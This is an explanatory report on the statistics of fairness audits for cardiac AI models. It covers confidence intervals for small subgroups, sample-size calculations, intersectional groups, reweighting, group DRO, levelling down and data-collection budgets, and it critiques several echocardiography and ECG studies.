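Aortic stenosis is a narrowing of the valve between the left ventricle and the body's main artery. The TMED-2 dataset has 599 echocardiograms that experts graded for stenosis. The Tufts team tested two models on separating scans with any stenosis from scans with none: SAMIL, which is trained on TMED-2, and PanEcho, a Yale model that performs 39 tasks.

TMED-2 comes with three random splits, each with about 120 test patients. The team trained SAMIL separately for each split. The table shows its AUROC and its balanced accuracy, which is the share of scans it graded correctly, averaged over three severity levels.

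| SAMIL | Scans: women, men | AUROC: women, men | Balanced accuracy: women, men |
|---|---|---|---|
| First split | 53, 67 | 0.99, 0.88 | 89%, 60% |
| Second split | 54, 65 | 0.95, 0.95 | 71%, 76% |
| Third split | 46, 74 | 0.99, 0.95 | 81%, 74% |
| Average | | 0.98, 0.93 | 81%, 70% |
| 95% interval, women | | 0.89 to 1.00 | 62% to 94% |
| 95% interval, men | | 0.80 to 0.99 | 50% to 84% |

SAMIL did better on women on average, although women were the minority in its training data. But balanced accuracy was 29 points higher for women in one split and 4 points higher for men in another. The intervals for women and men overlap widely. Two intervals can overlap a little even when the difference is significant, so the team also calculated an interval for the difference itself, which included zero.

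PanEcho showed a similar gap, with an average AUROC of 0.97 for women and 0.91 for men, but the paper's appendix has good evidence that this gap was due to chance. PanEcho learned from Yale's scans, so it had seen neither the training scans nor the test scans in TMED-2. On the training scans, a set about three times as large as the test set, its AUROC was 0.87 for women and 0.88 for men. Feeney and colleagues attribute the smaller sex differences on the training scans to better model fit. That explanation makes sense for SAMIL but can't apply to PanEcho, which never trained on those scans.

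The results by race were even less informative. Each test split had three to eight scans from Black, Asian or Latino patients, and every AUROC interval for these groups ran from 0 to 1. The audit has no results by age.

### What ten out of ten means

A test set is a sample of patients, and another sample would give a somewhat different sensitivity. A 95% confidence interval is a range that accounts for this variation. If many teams each tested the same model on their own random sample and calculated an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true sensitivity.

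For a share p measured on n patients, the usual approximation is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With a sensitivity of 80%, the margin of error is 11 points on 50 patients and 5.5 points on 200. Halving the margin takes four times as many patients.

The sample size for sensitivity is the number of diseased patients. In a test set of 1,000 women, if 5% have the disease, sensitivity is calculated from only 50 patients. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) state in *KAISEN* that, as a general rule, when an audit compares sensitivity between two groups, the effective sample size is the number of diseased patients in the smaller group.

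In TMED-2, healthy patients are scarcer than patients with stenosis. Only 51 of the 254 scans from women show no stenosis, so a test split has about ten. AUROC compares diseased patients with healthy ones, so this small number limits its precision for women, no matter how many women with stenosis the split includes.

The approximation breaks down when a model gets everything right. If it detects 10 of 10 diseased patients, p(1 − p) is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, 100%. The exact method asks instead how low the true sensitivity could be before ten out of ten became implausible. The chance of catching all ten is the sensitivity multiplied by itself ten times. Setting this equal to 2.5%, half of the 5% that a 95% interval leaves out, gives

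lower limit = 0.025^(1/10) = 0.69.

So a perfect score on ten patients is compatible with a model that misses three in ten.

Ozek and colleagues' 2026 ECG model had perfect sensitivity for a low ejection fraction in four racial groups. The counts below come from each group's size and prevalence. The last column gives the chance of a perfect score if the group's true sensitivity were 81.2%, the figure for all patients.

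| Group | Diseased patients | Detected | Lower limit of sensitivity | Chance of a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 7 | 7 | 59% | 23% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 5 | 5 | 48% | 35% |
| Other or multiple race | 5 | 5 | 48% | 35% |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 1 | 1 | 3% | 81% |

None of these results is evidence that the model works better, or even as well, in these groups.

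### The sample-size calculation

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects a gap of a given size if the gap exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, adapt the standard formula to fairness measures. For a gap in sensitivity between two equally large groups with the same prevalence, it becomes

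patients per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] / [prevalence × (s₁ − s₂)²].

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two sensitivities. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Leaving out the prevalence gives the number of diseased patients. To tell 90% from 80%, that is

7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196.

At a prevalence of 5%, finding 196 diseased patients takes about 4,000 patients in each group.

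| True sensitivities | Diseased patients per group | All patients per group at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | 59 | 1,200 |
| 90% and 80% | 196 | 3,900 |
| 90% and 85% | 683 | 13,700 |

By the same reasoning, a TMED-2 test split, with about ten healthy women and fifteen healthy men, would detect a gap between 90% and 80% specificity roughly one time in ten. The test set of Ozek and colleagues, with about 125 diseased women and 231 diseased men, had roughly a 70% chance of detecting the gap if a model caught 90% of the men and 80% of the women.

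Singh and colleagues show that an audit is most efficient when it divides its patients in proportion to how variable the measure is in each group. Sensitivity is more variable where disease is rarer. At the prevalence in Ozek and colleagues' data (6.1% in women, 11.3% in men), the smallest test set that could detect the same gap with 80% power would have about 3,200 women and 1,800 men. A test set with equal numbers of women and men would need about 400 more patients in total.

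The formula is only a guide, because researchers must guess the sensitivities before the study begins and because it assumes a random sample of the patients on whom doctors will use the model.

### "No significant difference"

A significance test assumes that two groups have the same sensitivity and measures how unlikely the observed difference would be if that were true. With very few patients, even a large difference can arise by chance, so a small study will usually find no significant difference whether or not the model is fair.

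*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an optimist, who presumes a model fair until the data prove otherwise, from a pessimist, who presumes it unfair. Suppose a hospital requires 70% accuracy in every group. The optimist rejects the model only if the upper end of the interval around a group's measured accuracy is below 70%, while the pessimist accepts it only if the lower end is above 70%. In a group of 20 patients, the model passes the optimist's test with 11 correct answers (55%) but needs 17 (85%) to pass the pessimist's. With 1,000 patients, the passing scores are much closer, at about 68% and 72%.

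The optimist's rule can reward a developer for testing few women over 80, because a model almost always passes when the group is small enough. The pessimist's rule rewards testing more of them and seems the better default for a medical product. But a good model can fail under this rule for lack of data, and some groups are so small that the model may never pass for them.

The pessimist's approach also works for gaps between groups. The auditor chooses an equivalence margin, the largest acceptable gap, and calls the model's performance equivalent between groups only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies inside that margin. Auditors conventionally use a 90% interval, which gives a 5% risk of error on each side.

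In the test by Ozek and colleagues, sensitivity was almost the same for women and men, but the 90% interval for the difference runs from about 7 points lower for men to 7 points lower for women. The result shows equivalence within a margin of 10 points but not within 5. If a model's true sensitivity is 85% in both groups, proving equivalence within 10 points takes about 220 diseased patients per group, and within 5 points about 870.

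The same study shows why each measure needs its own confidence interval. Sensitivity was 6.6 points higher in patients over 75 than in those under 60, but the 95% interval runs from 3 points lower to 16 points higher, so the difference may be due to chance. Specificity was 17 points lower in the older group, with a narrower interval of 14 to 20 points. The sensitivity interval is wider because each age group had only about 110 to 120 diseased patients, compared with more than 1,000 disease-free ones.

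The margin can't be derived from statistics. Singh and colleagues suggest basing it on the inequality in existing care, which is practical but could allow a model to pass even if it repeats that inequality. The auditor should set and publish the margin before seeing the results.

### A second echocardiography study

A Swedish study of women and men has the same problem. *Evaluating sex bias in artificial intelligence-based echocardiographic analysis* (Fredlund Blixt and Bjällmark, 2026) compared US2.ai, a commercial program that measures the heart from ultrasound images, with cardiologists' reports for 95 women and 88 men at a hospital in Jönköping. The program's AUROC for recognizing an abnormal ejection fraction was 0.98 for women and 0.93 for men, by coincidence the same figures as SAMIL's.

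The researchers took the small differences in AUROC as a sign that the program classifies women and men equally well. But only 30 women and 29 men had an abnormal ejection fraction. With the standard formula for AUROC uncertainty, the interval for the gap runs from about 3 points worse for women to 12 points worse for men. For one measure of how the heart fills, the researchers couldn't calculate an AUROC for men because none of them had an abnormal value.

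The study found significant differences between men and women in the size of the program's errors on two of seven measurements. The program was less accurate in men for the speed of blood leaking through a valve and in women for the filling measure. Both P values were about 0.001 or lower, so the differences would remain significant after correction for seven tests. Because the differences are in opposite directions, they support the paper's conclusion that there was no consistent bias against one sex.

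Its estimates of ejection fraction also varied more around the cardiologists' estimates in men than in women. A difference in case mix may explain this, since Fredlund Blixt and Bjällmark note that agreement was worse at low ejection fractions, and the men with weak hearts had lower values than the women (36% against 43% on average). The comparison also leaves out four women and nine men whose scans the program couldn't process, which a doctor would also count as failures.

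### False alarms from many comparisons

A test at the 5% level flags one fair comparison in twenty by chance. Ozek and colleagues list results for 29 subgroups, defined by sex, age, race, hospital system, care setting and illness. If someone tested each against the remaining patients and the model were equally good for all, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.95²⁹ = 77%,

assuming independent tests. These subgroups overlap, so the true figure would differ somewhat.

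The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses this correction when comparing each subgroup with everyone else. With 29 tests, a P value would have to be below 0.0017, and detecting a gap between 90% and 80% would take nearly 400 diseased patients per group instead of 196. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups rather than the chance of any false alarm. Feeney and colleagues point out that their samples were too small for the subgroup results to reach significance even before such a correction.

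Either correction makes real gaps harder to find, especially in the smallest groups, which had the least statistical power to begin with. An auditor can limit this loss of power by naming a few important comparisons in advance, such as women against men and over-80s against younger patients, and treating the rest as hypotheses to test in another study.

### Women over 80

Checking a model's performance in women and in older patients separately can miss a problem in older women. In this invented example, a model detects 80% of diseased patients in each sex and each age group.

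| Diseased patients detected | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and under | 130 of 150 (87%) | 110 of 150 (73%) | 240 of 300 (80%) |
| Over 80 | 30 of 50 (60%) | 50 of 50 (100%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| All ages | 160 of 200 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |

Only the middle cells show that it misses 40% of the women over 80.

Groups shrink quickly when patients are divided by more than one characteristic. In the test set of Ozek and colleagues, 119 patients over 75 had a low ejection fraction. About 42 of them would be women if the proportion were the same as among all diseased patients. A sensitivity of 81% measured on 42 women has a confidence interval from about 67% to 90%. Dividing the patients by sex, three age bands and eight racial categories would produce 48 groups with an average of seven diseased patients each.

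*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) reports an audit that looked for groups of patients about whom equally accurate models disagree. Of the groups defined by one trait, 75% were large enough for adequate statistical power, compared with 31% of those defined by two traits and none of those defined by three.

At Stanford, 11.3% of patients were aged 80 or over. If half of this group were women, a hospital with a similar mix would need test data on about 70,000 patients to include 4,000 women of that age, the number required at 5% prevalence. Large archives have that many ECGs, but few have matching echocardiograms for so many people.

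As a shortcut, Kearns and colleagues propose multiplying each group's gap by the group's share of the population, so that noisy results from small groups count for less. Himmelreich and colleagues rightly object that this lowers the standard for small groups. If women over 80 were 6% of patients, a model with a miss rate 20 percentage points higher for them would have a weighted gap of only 1.2 points.

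### Methods for small groups

The table shows what six methods make of ten diseased patients detected out of ten.

| Method | 95% interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Usual approximation | 100% to 100% |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 100% to 100% |
| Bootstrap with one added success and one added failure | 75% to 100% |
| Wilson interval | 72% to 100% |
| Bayesian estimate with a flat prior | 72% to 99.8% |
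| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval | 69% to 100% |

The exact interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time but is a little wider than necessary. Wilson's interval is narrower and contains the true value close to 95% of the time on average. Either is a sound choice for sensitivity or specificity in a small group.

The bootstrap draws patients at random from the test set, allowing repeats, to make a new set of the same size. It recalculates the measure on that set, repeats this a thousand times or more, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. This works for almost any measure, but if the model detected all ten of ten patients, every resample will also show perfect detection and the interval will shrink to a single point. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, warn that such intervals hide the uncertainty about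 patients who weren't in the sample. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) recommends adding one invented success and one invented failure before resampling, which gave acceptable intervals at every sample size tested.

Another problem is that AUROC can't be calculated when a resample contains only diseased or only healthy patients. The Tufts results suggest that the team's program counted these cases as zero. PanEcho ranked the few Black patients perfectly in all three test splits, so every resample with both kinds of patient must also give 1.00, yet the paper reports an average of 0.82 and an interval from 0 to 1. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* skips resamples with only one kind of patient, but here that would have given an interval from 1.00 to 1.00, which is worse. The Tufts appendix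 reports that same interval for PanEcho on the nine or ten Latino patients in each training set.

To avoid this, the software package *meval* (2025) switches from DeLong's method, a standard formula for AUROC uncertainty, to Newcombe's method when a group has 50 patients or fewer or the model ranks them perfectly. By that rule, one of the three splits of TMED-2 would need Newcombe's method even for women as a whole.

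A Bayesian estimate starts from a prior, which describes which values are plausible before seeing the data, and updates it with the results. A flat prior treats every sensitivity from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The interval stays wide when there are few patients, and the prior matters less as the number of patients grows. An auditor could instead use a prior centred on the model's overall sensitivity. That narrows the interval, but it also pulls a small group's result towards the average and could hide the gap the audit is meant to detect.

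*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. It compares how often a model gives a favourable prediction inside and outside a group. The procedure uses the usual approximation if each prediction was given to at least 30 people inside the group and at least 30 outside it. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian estimate with a flat prior. In census data on income, one group had just two people. The approximation and the bootstrap both put the group's disadvantage between 19 and 20 percentage points. The Bayesian interval ran from 19 points of disadvantage to 49 points of advantage, a width that reflects how little data two people provide. For a group of 210, all three methods gave nearly the same answer.

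The team also calculates the smallest group in which any result could be significant. By similar reasoning, the ECG model, which has 81.2% sensitivity overall, would have to detect every diseased patient in a group with at least 18 of them before anyone could say it worked better for that group than average. The four groups with perfect scores have exactly 18 diseased patients between them, so merging them would just reach significance, but the patients in the merged group would have little in common.

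Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, had the same objection to their own earlier audit of a COVID-19 risk model, which had merged everyone who was neither White nor Black. Their alternative borrows information from other patients. In simplified form, it rests on the identity

group's miss rate = overall miss rate × (group's share of missed patients / group's share of diseased patients).

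If women over 80 are 10% of the diseased patients but 15% of those the model missed, their miss rate is 1.5 times the average. This formula gives the same answer as counting patients directly. It improves on counting only when the shares are estimated with statistical models fitted to all patients' data, including records from outside the audit that have no diagnosis or prediction.

In simulations, this method gave usable estimates for groups in which direct counting failed, and the estimates varied less from sample to sample. It assumes that patients with the same recorded characteristics have the same risk of disease whatever group they belong to. That assumption is doubtful for women and men with heart disease, because hospital records rarely capture everything that makes their risks differ. Wastvedt and colleagues report that their estimates still performed well in simulations that broke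 this assumption.

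## Reweighting and oversampling the patients already collected

A developer whose training data include 900 men and 100 women may be unable to recruit 800 more women. The usual alternative is to rebalance the existing records by giving the women's records more weight, duplicating them, or discarding some of the men's. These methods change how much each record influences training, but they don't add new patients.

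### Weights, copies and blends

Reweighting multiplies each record's loss by a weight before the training program takes the average. With N records in G groups, a record from group g, which has n_g records, gets the weight

N / (G × n_g).

Here each man's record gets a weight of 1,000 / (2 × 900) = 0.56 and each woman's gets 1,000 / (2 × 100) = 5, so the total weight is 500 for each sex.

This has a statistical price. Half of the new average depends on only 100 women, so it varies more from sample to sample than a plain average of 1,000 records. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision, assuming that records vary equally in both groups:

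(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (900 × 0.56² + 100 × 5²) ≈ 360.

Oversampling draws each woman's record nine times as often as each man's. The ratio of the weights, 5 to 0.56, is also nine to one, so on average the two methods change the model in the same direction. However, a reweighted batch of 64 has about six women, whose large weights make the model's updates vary more from batch to batch, while an oversampled batch has about 32 women's records, many of which the network has already been trained on several times.

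SMOTE, which Straw and colleagues used on the UCI data, blends records instead of copying them. It picks a real woman, A, finds a similar one with the same diagnosis, B, and places a new record at a random point between them:

new record = A + u × (B − A), with u between 0 and 1.

Interpolating a quarter of the way from a 70-year-old woman with an ejection fraction of 30% to a 78-year-old woman with 38% creates an artificial 72-year-old woman with 32%. This works better for tables of measurements than for raw ECGs, because averaging two traces whose heartbeats fall at different times gives a trace that no heart produces, with twice as many spikes at half the height.

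Undersampling keeps a random 100 of the 900 men and discards the rest. The effective sample size drops to 200, and the model loses most of what it could have learned about both sexes from the men's records.

Reweighting and oversampling add no information about patients who were never recorded. If the 100 women include no healthy woman over 80, there is no such record to weight or copy, and SMOTE can only interpolate between the women in the dataset. These methods also leave the number of women in the learning-curve formula at 100.

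Reweighting can still help women when the model is too simple. In the earlier example of a single voltage cut-off for both sexes, these weights would have the same effect as training on equal numbers of women and men, lowering women's error and raising men's.

### Balanced by sex but not by diagnosis

Suppose 270 of the 900 men and 10 of the 100 women have the disease. The table shows the total weight of each kind of patient under two schemes.

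| Patients | Records | Balanced by sex | Balanced by sex within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with disease | 270 | 150 | 250 |
| Men without | 630 | 350 | 250 |
| Women with disease | 10 | 50 | 250 |
| Women without | 90 | 450 | 250 |

Balancing by sex gives women half of the total weight but only a quarter of the weight among diseased patients (50 of 200), so a network can still use sex as a shortcut for predicting disease.

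The weights in the last column remove that shortcut by treating the four kinds of patient as four groups. But each ill woman now has a weight of 25, so ten women supply a quarter of the training signal, and the effective sample size is only about 137. The scheme also makes the disease look equally common in both sexes, at 50%. As with matching cases to controls, the scores then need recalibrating, and the model loses any real difference in risk between the sexes. This may be why, in the outpatient study that Mihan and colleagues describe, only resampling by cases narrowed the gap between women and men, and did so with some loss of accuracy.

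### Training for the worst-off group

Weights based on group size assume that the smallest group is the one with the worst results. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, looks at the results instead. It searches for the model whose highest group loss is as low as possible. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give each group a weight q and update it throughout training. In simplified form, the update is

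new q_g = q_g × exp(η × loss_g) / (sum of the same product over all groups),

where η sets how fast the weights move. The program then adjusts the model, with each record counting in proportion to its group's q.

Suppose women and men start with a weight of 0.5 each, the women's loss is 0.5, the men's is 0.3, and η is 1. After one update the women's weight is 0.55, and after ten it would be 0.88 if the losses stayed the same. In practice the women's loss should fall as their weight grows, which slows the shift.

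Sagawa and colleagues compared the method with ordinary training and with sampling every group equally often, on three tasks that were not medical. They defined each group by a trait and the correct answer together, as in the last column of the table above. One task was to tell blond hair from dark in photographs of celebrities, and its smallest group was blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 training images. The table gives accuracy in the worst group.

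| Task | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds and land birds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Hair color | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Relation between two sentences | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by between 1.4 and 3.5 points. Its lead over equal sampling on the hair color task is only about one and a half standard errors, so it could be due to chance, but its lead on the sentence task is clear. The gains came mainly from stopping the network from relying on a strong false clue in each task, such as the water behind most of the water birds. A shortage of women in ECG data need not create a clue like that.

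Comparing groups by their loss also causes problems when disease is more common in one group. A model that gave every Stanford patient the average risk for their age group would have a loss of 0.65 in patients over 80 and 0.30 in those under 40, because heart failure is harder to predict at a prevalence of 35.6% than at 8.7%. Group DRO would treat patients over 80 as the worst-off group even if the model read ECGs equally well at every age. If their loss can't fall any further, nearly all the weight moves to them, and the loss of younger patients can rise to the same level without affecting the objective.

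*A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary training with balanced sampling, a separate model for each group, and five forms of group distributionally robust optimization (DRO), including one that corrects for prevalence. The models used hospital records, not ECGs, to predict deaths, long stays and readmissions in three databases, the largest with 212,140 patients. With few exceptions, none of the alternatives beat ordinary training on all patients' data for any group.

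When models predicted deaths in the largest database, balanced sampling improved calibration for Black patients, and training a separate model for each group improved it for people under 45. Group DRO slightly improved calibration for patients aged 75 to 90 but tended to make predictions worse for younger patients. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that helping a particular group may require data from more patients or more informative measurements.

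Their study is the best evidence here on medical data, but it doesn't establish what happens when a group is severely underrepresented. Women were 57% of the largest database, and patients aged 75 to 90 were 17%. The team acknowledges that the methods might help more with small or very unbalanced datasets.

### Why the weights can stop working

A large network can learn to classify every training record correctly, and reweighting the records then has little effect. If the network gives the right answer a probability of 0.999, the penalty is about 0.001, and multiplying it by five raises it only to 0.005. The network also makes no training errors at that point, so reweighting cannot reduce them for one sex by allowing more for the other.

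Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested weighting on networks trained to distinguish 5,000 pictures of cats from 5,000 of dogs. They weighted either class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labeled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, there was no clear relationship between the two. On an average test image, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point.

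The explanation comes from simpler, linear networks. Once such a network separates the two classes perfectly, further training moves the boundary towards the position furthest from the nearest records on either side. That position depends on where the records lie, not on their weights. A copied record lies in the same place as the original, so the effect of oversampling should fade too. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) extended the theory to deep networks in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), the weights can still matter when training ends after a limited number of steps.

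Byrd and Lipton restored part of the weights' effect with L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameter values in a network and so keeps it from fitting every record perfectly. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not help. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) also found that L2 regularization helped and dropout did not. Byrd and Lipton point out that this remedy is awkward because the weights' influence then depends on a setting unrelated to group size.

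Group DRO also loses its advantage when networks fit the training data completely. When Sagawa and colleagues trained networks this way to classify hair color, accuracy in the worst group was 41.1% with either group DRO or ordinary training. When they stopped training early, it was 88.3% with group DRO and 25.0% with ordinary training.

Developers of ECG models often stop training once results on the tuning patients no longer improve, so reweighting may affect these models more than it affected the cat and dog networks. Developers can easily check this by training the same network with and without reweighting and comparing results for each group.

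### Graph attention on PTB-XL

Two ECG methods published in 2026 go further and build age and sex into the training. The first, Naeem's network, sorts PTB-XL recordings into five broad diagnostic categories. It encodes each of the twelve leads as 128 numbers and then combines information from related leads. The patient's age and sex determine how much the links between leads depend on anatomy rather than on the similarity of the signals, and they are also used to rescale and shift the numbers at each stage. Training also includes the penalty described earlier on gaps between women and men.

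Naeem trained the network on 15,055 recordings, tested it on 3,226, and compared it with nine other networks. These included ResNet-50, a standard network, and two versions of it, one trained with reweighting and the other with an adversary that discouraged it from encoding age or sex. The table gives the F-measure.

| Network | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.899 | 0.761 | 0.139 |
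| ResNet-50, reweighted | 0.871 | 0.811 | 0.061 |
| ResNet-50 with adversary | 0.846 | 0.812 | 0.034 |
| Naeem's earlier network | 0.887 | 0.853 | 0.034 |
| Naeem's new network | 0.903 | 0.887 | 0.016 |

Naeem doubled the weight of women's records in PTB-XL, which was far more than needed to correct a shortage. The dataset is almost balanced by sex, so the doubling gave women's records about two-thirds of the total weight.

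The new network's F-measure ranged from 0.911 in men under 40 to 0.868 in women over 75. It takes only about two hours to train and a twentieth of a second to process each recording on an ordinary processor. Without each patient's age and sex, its F-measure fell from 0.895 to 0.876, and the largest gap in error rates between the sexes rose from 0.042 to 0.076.

With about 1,600 test recordings per sex, chance could move the gap by roughly 0.02, so a fall from 0.139 to 0.016 would be far too large for chance to explain. The F-measure for women over 75 was 0.028 higher than with the earlier network, but that could be chance, because there were only 93 recordings and a simple percentage measured on that many has a margin of error of about 7 points. The paper's "95% CIs" can't rule this out, because they are one standard deviation either side of the average of five training runs and don't account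 for which patients were in the test set.

The bigger problem is that the paper's figures contradict one another:

- The overall F-measure should be the average of the five categories, which is 0.858, not the reported 0.895. The same calculation for AUROC gives 0.922 instead of 0.976. That is slightly below the 0.925 to 0.939 that the paper quotes for standard networks.
- The age and sex groups add up to 1,454 recordings, less than half of the test set. Women are 52.4% or 52.5% of every age group, which is suspiciously even. These counts may come from the paper's overall sex split, which is probably reversed, and not from the recordings.
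- Naeem says that a Chinese dataset served only for testing, but the table of design choices lists training on several datasets as part of the full model.

The large initial gap between the sexes is also hard to explain. The network was a standard one trained on nearly balanced data, and the 56 Challenge algorithms, whose training data included PTB-XL, had similar F-measures for women and men. An independent group needs to rerun the experiment before anyone relies on the results.

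### Anomaly detection for rare diagnoses

For *Demographic-Aware Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection Pretraining for Equitable Rare Cardiac Diagnosis*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had 1,089,367 ECGs, far more data than Naeem had. They were mainly concerned with rare diagnoses rather than underrepresented patients. Of the 116 ECG findings in the data, 43 appeared fewer than 400 times each. Men supplied just over half of the recordings.

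Their network first learns to restore hidden parts of an ECG, both across the whole recording and within single heartbeats. At the same time, it learns to estimate the patient's age and sex, along with measurements such as heart rate and the PR interval. A recording that it restores badly is probably abnormal. The team then trained the network and a classifier for the 116 findings together on ECGs recorded up to 2020, and tested them on 189,440 ECGs from 2021.

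| Method | AUROC, common findings | AUROC, rare findings |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 0.940 | 0.858 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.937 | 0.886 |
| Momentum contrast | 0.964 | 0.808 |
| Earlier anomaly detection method | 0.932 | 0.893 |
| Huang and colleagues | 0.969 | 0.947 |

The gain on rare findings looks real, but its size is uncertain. The rare test set had only 386 ECGs, and six of the 43 rare findings did not occur in it. The new method beat the best alternative by 0.054, which is smaller than the published margin of error for either method (0.072 for the new one and 0.099 for the alternative). But the new method also came first on PTB-XL and on 1,385 unusual ECGs from another Shanghai hospital, where its AUROC was 0.854 and the next best was 0.790.

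There is much less evidence on fairness. AUROC was 0.8 points higher for men than for women, sensitivity 1.2 points and specificity 1.7 points. Specificity was above 90% between the ages of 10 and 90 but 85% in people over 90. Huang and colleagues suggest that the training data included too few of the oldest patients, or that these patients' hearts and illnesses differ. They give no results by sex or age for any of the other methods, so we can't tell whether their method narrowed a gap or there was no gap to begin with.

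It is also unclear whether the demographic part helped much. In a test of the anomaly detector alone, adding the task of estimating age, sex and the ECG measurements raised AUROC from 0.909 to 0.912. For rare findings, AUROC rose from 0.883 to 0.896, with sensitivity up by 8 points and specificity down by 7. The paper says this task guides the network towards "demographic invariance", but it should do the opposite, because the network must keep information about a patient's sex to estimate it. That information could still be useful, because a normal QTc is longer in women.

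The team optimized the full method, cutting its time per ECG on an ordinary processor from 10 seconds to 2.65 seconds. This is still slower than Naeem's network but fast enough for a hospital.

### Equality by making one group worse off

Naeem's table also illustrates a general objection to fairness methods, which is that they can narrow a gap by making results worse for the group that was doing better. The adversarial version of ResNet-50 has a much smaller gap than the reweighted one (0.034 against 0.061), but women's results are practically the same in both (0.812 and 0.811). Nearly all of the reduction comes from worse results for men. Under the paper's criterion, a model is acceptable if its largest gap in error rates is below 0.10. The adversarial version passes and the reweighted one fails, so a hospital using this criterion would choose the adversarial version even though it is worse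 for men and practically no better for women.

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) use "levelling down" to mean closing a gap between groups by making a model perform worse for the group it serves better. In their main example, a model for predicting lung cancer misses more cases in Black patients than in white patients. Its developers first flag more of the Black patients whose predictions are uncertain, which finds more cancers but also causes some false alarms. A gap still remains when further changes of this kind would reduce accuracy too much. The developers can then close it only by flagging fewer white patients, which leaves more cancers undetected and helps no Black patient.

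Levelling down is a predictable result of asking for the most accurate model that treats groups equally. Changing the prediction for a patient the model is uncertain about reduces accuracy only slightly, and both groups have such patients. The most accurate way to equalize sensitivity is therefore to flag more people in the worse-served group and fewer in the other. Raising the worse-served group's sensitivity to match the other's would mean flagging patients the model is more confident are healthy, and lose more accuracy. Mittelstadt and colleagues found levelling down in the standard examples of two popular fairness toolkits, including an example that reweighted credit records, which raised women's results and lowered men's. They also cite work by Zietlow and colleagues on computer vision, where most fairness methods reduced average sensitivity in every group.

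Mittelstadt and colleagues object to levelling down, where the better-served group loses and the other group gains nothing. Other losses do help the worse-served group, as when a single voltage cut-off means that women's error can fall only if men's rises. The two kinds of loss can be difficult to tell apart in practice, and a paper that reports only the size of the gap hides both. Papers should at least report each group's results before and after the change. Mittelstadt and colleagues still see gap measures as useful warnings, but object to using them as the rule for choosing a model.

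The philosopher Larry Temkin, who values equality in itself, accepts that levelling down makes an outcome better in one respect but says it can still be worse overall. His view gives little support to levelling down in heart screening, where it means missing diagnoses. A more practical defence is that sharing the harm might push developers to build a better model. This seems a poor reason to miss disease in patients today, particularly when a regulator could demand the better model directly.

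Worst-group training partly avoids the objection to equalizing, because shrinking a gap doesn't count as progress unless the worst-off group improves. Pfohl and colleagues present it as an alternative for that reason. But the other groups' results can still decline, as long as they stay above the worst-off group's.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates instead. A regulator might require a sensitivity of at least 80% in every group and leave any group above that level alone. This is the most convincing reply for a screening test, but it can still leave one group with more false positives. Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.88 in men and 0.82 in women, with scores that follow the bell curves used for the Stanford model. If each sex's threshold were set to give exactly 80% sensitivity, specificity would be 79% in men and 67% in women. The model would find ill women as often as ill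 men, but about a third of healthy women would have an unnecessary echocardiogram, compared with about a fifth of healthy men.

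## Collecting more data from women and older patients

After reweighting the records of 100 women, a developer still has data from only 100 women. Collecting ECGs from more women raises that number but costs money, so a developer who can afford 1,000 more ECGs has to decide which patients to collect them from.

### Where the next record cuts error most

Suppose the part of a group's error that more data can remove is 1/√n, where n is the number of training patients from that group. The training set has 1,000 women and 9,000 men. Adding 1,000 women would lower the error for women by

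1/√1,000 − 1/√2,000 = 0.0316 − 0.0224 ≈ 0.009,

or nearly one percentage point. Adding 1,000 men would lower the error for men by

1/√9,000 − 1/√10,000 = 0.0105 − 0.0100 ≈ 0.0005.

Each woman's record helps about 17 times as much as a man's, so buying women's records is the better choice unless they cost more than about 17 times as much each.

The same reasoning gives a rule for larger budgets. On this curve, one more record lowers its group's error by about 1/(2 × n^1.5). Multiply that by the group's share of future patients and divide by the cost of a record. When the result is the same for every group, moving money between groups no longer lowers the average error. The best group sizes are therefore in proportion to

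(share of future patients / cost per record)^(2/3).

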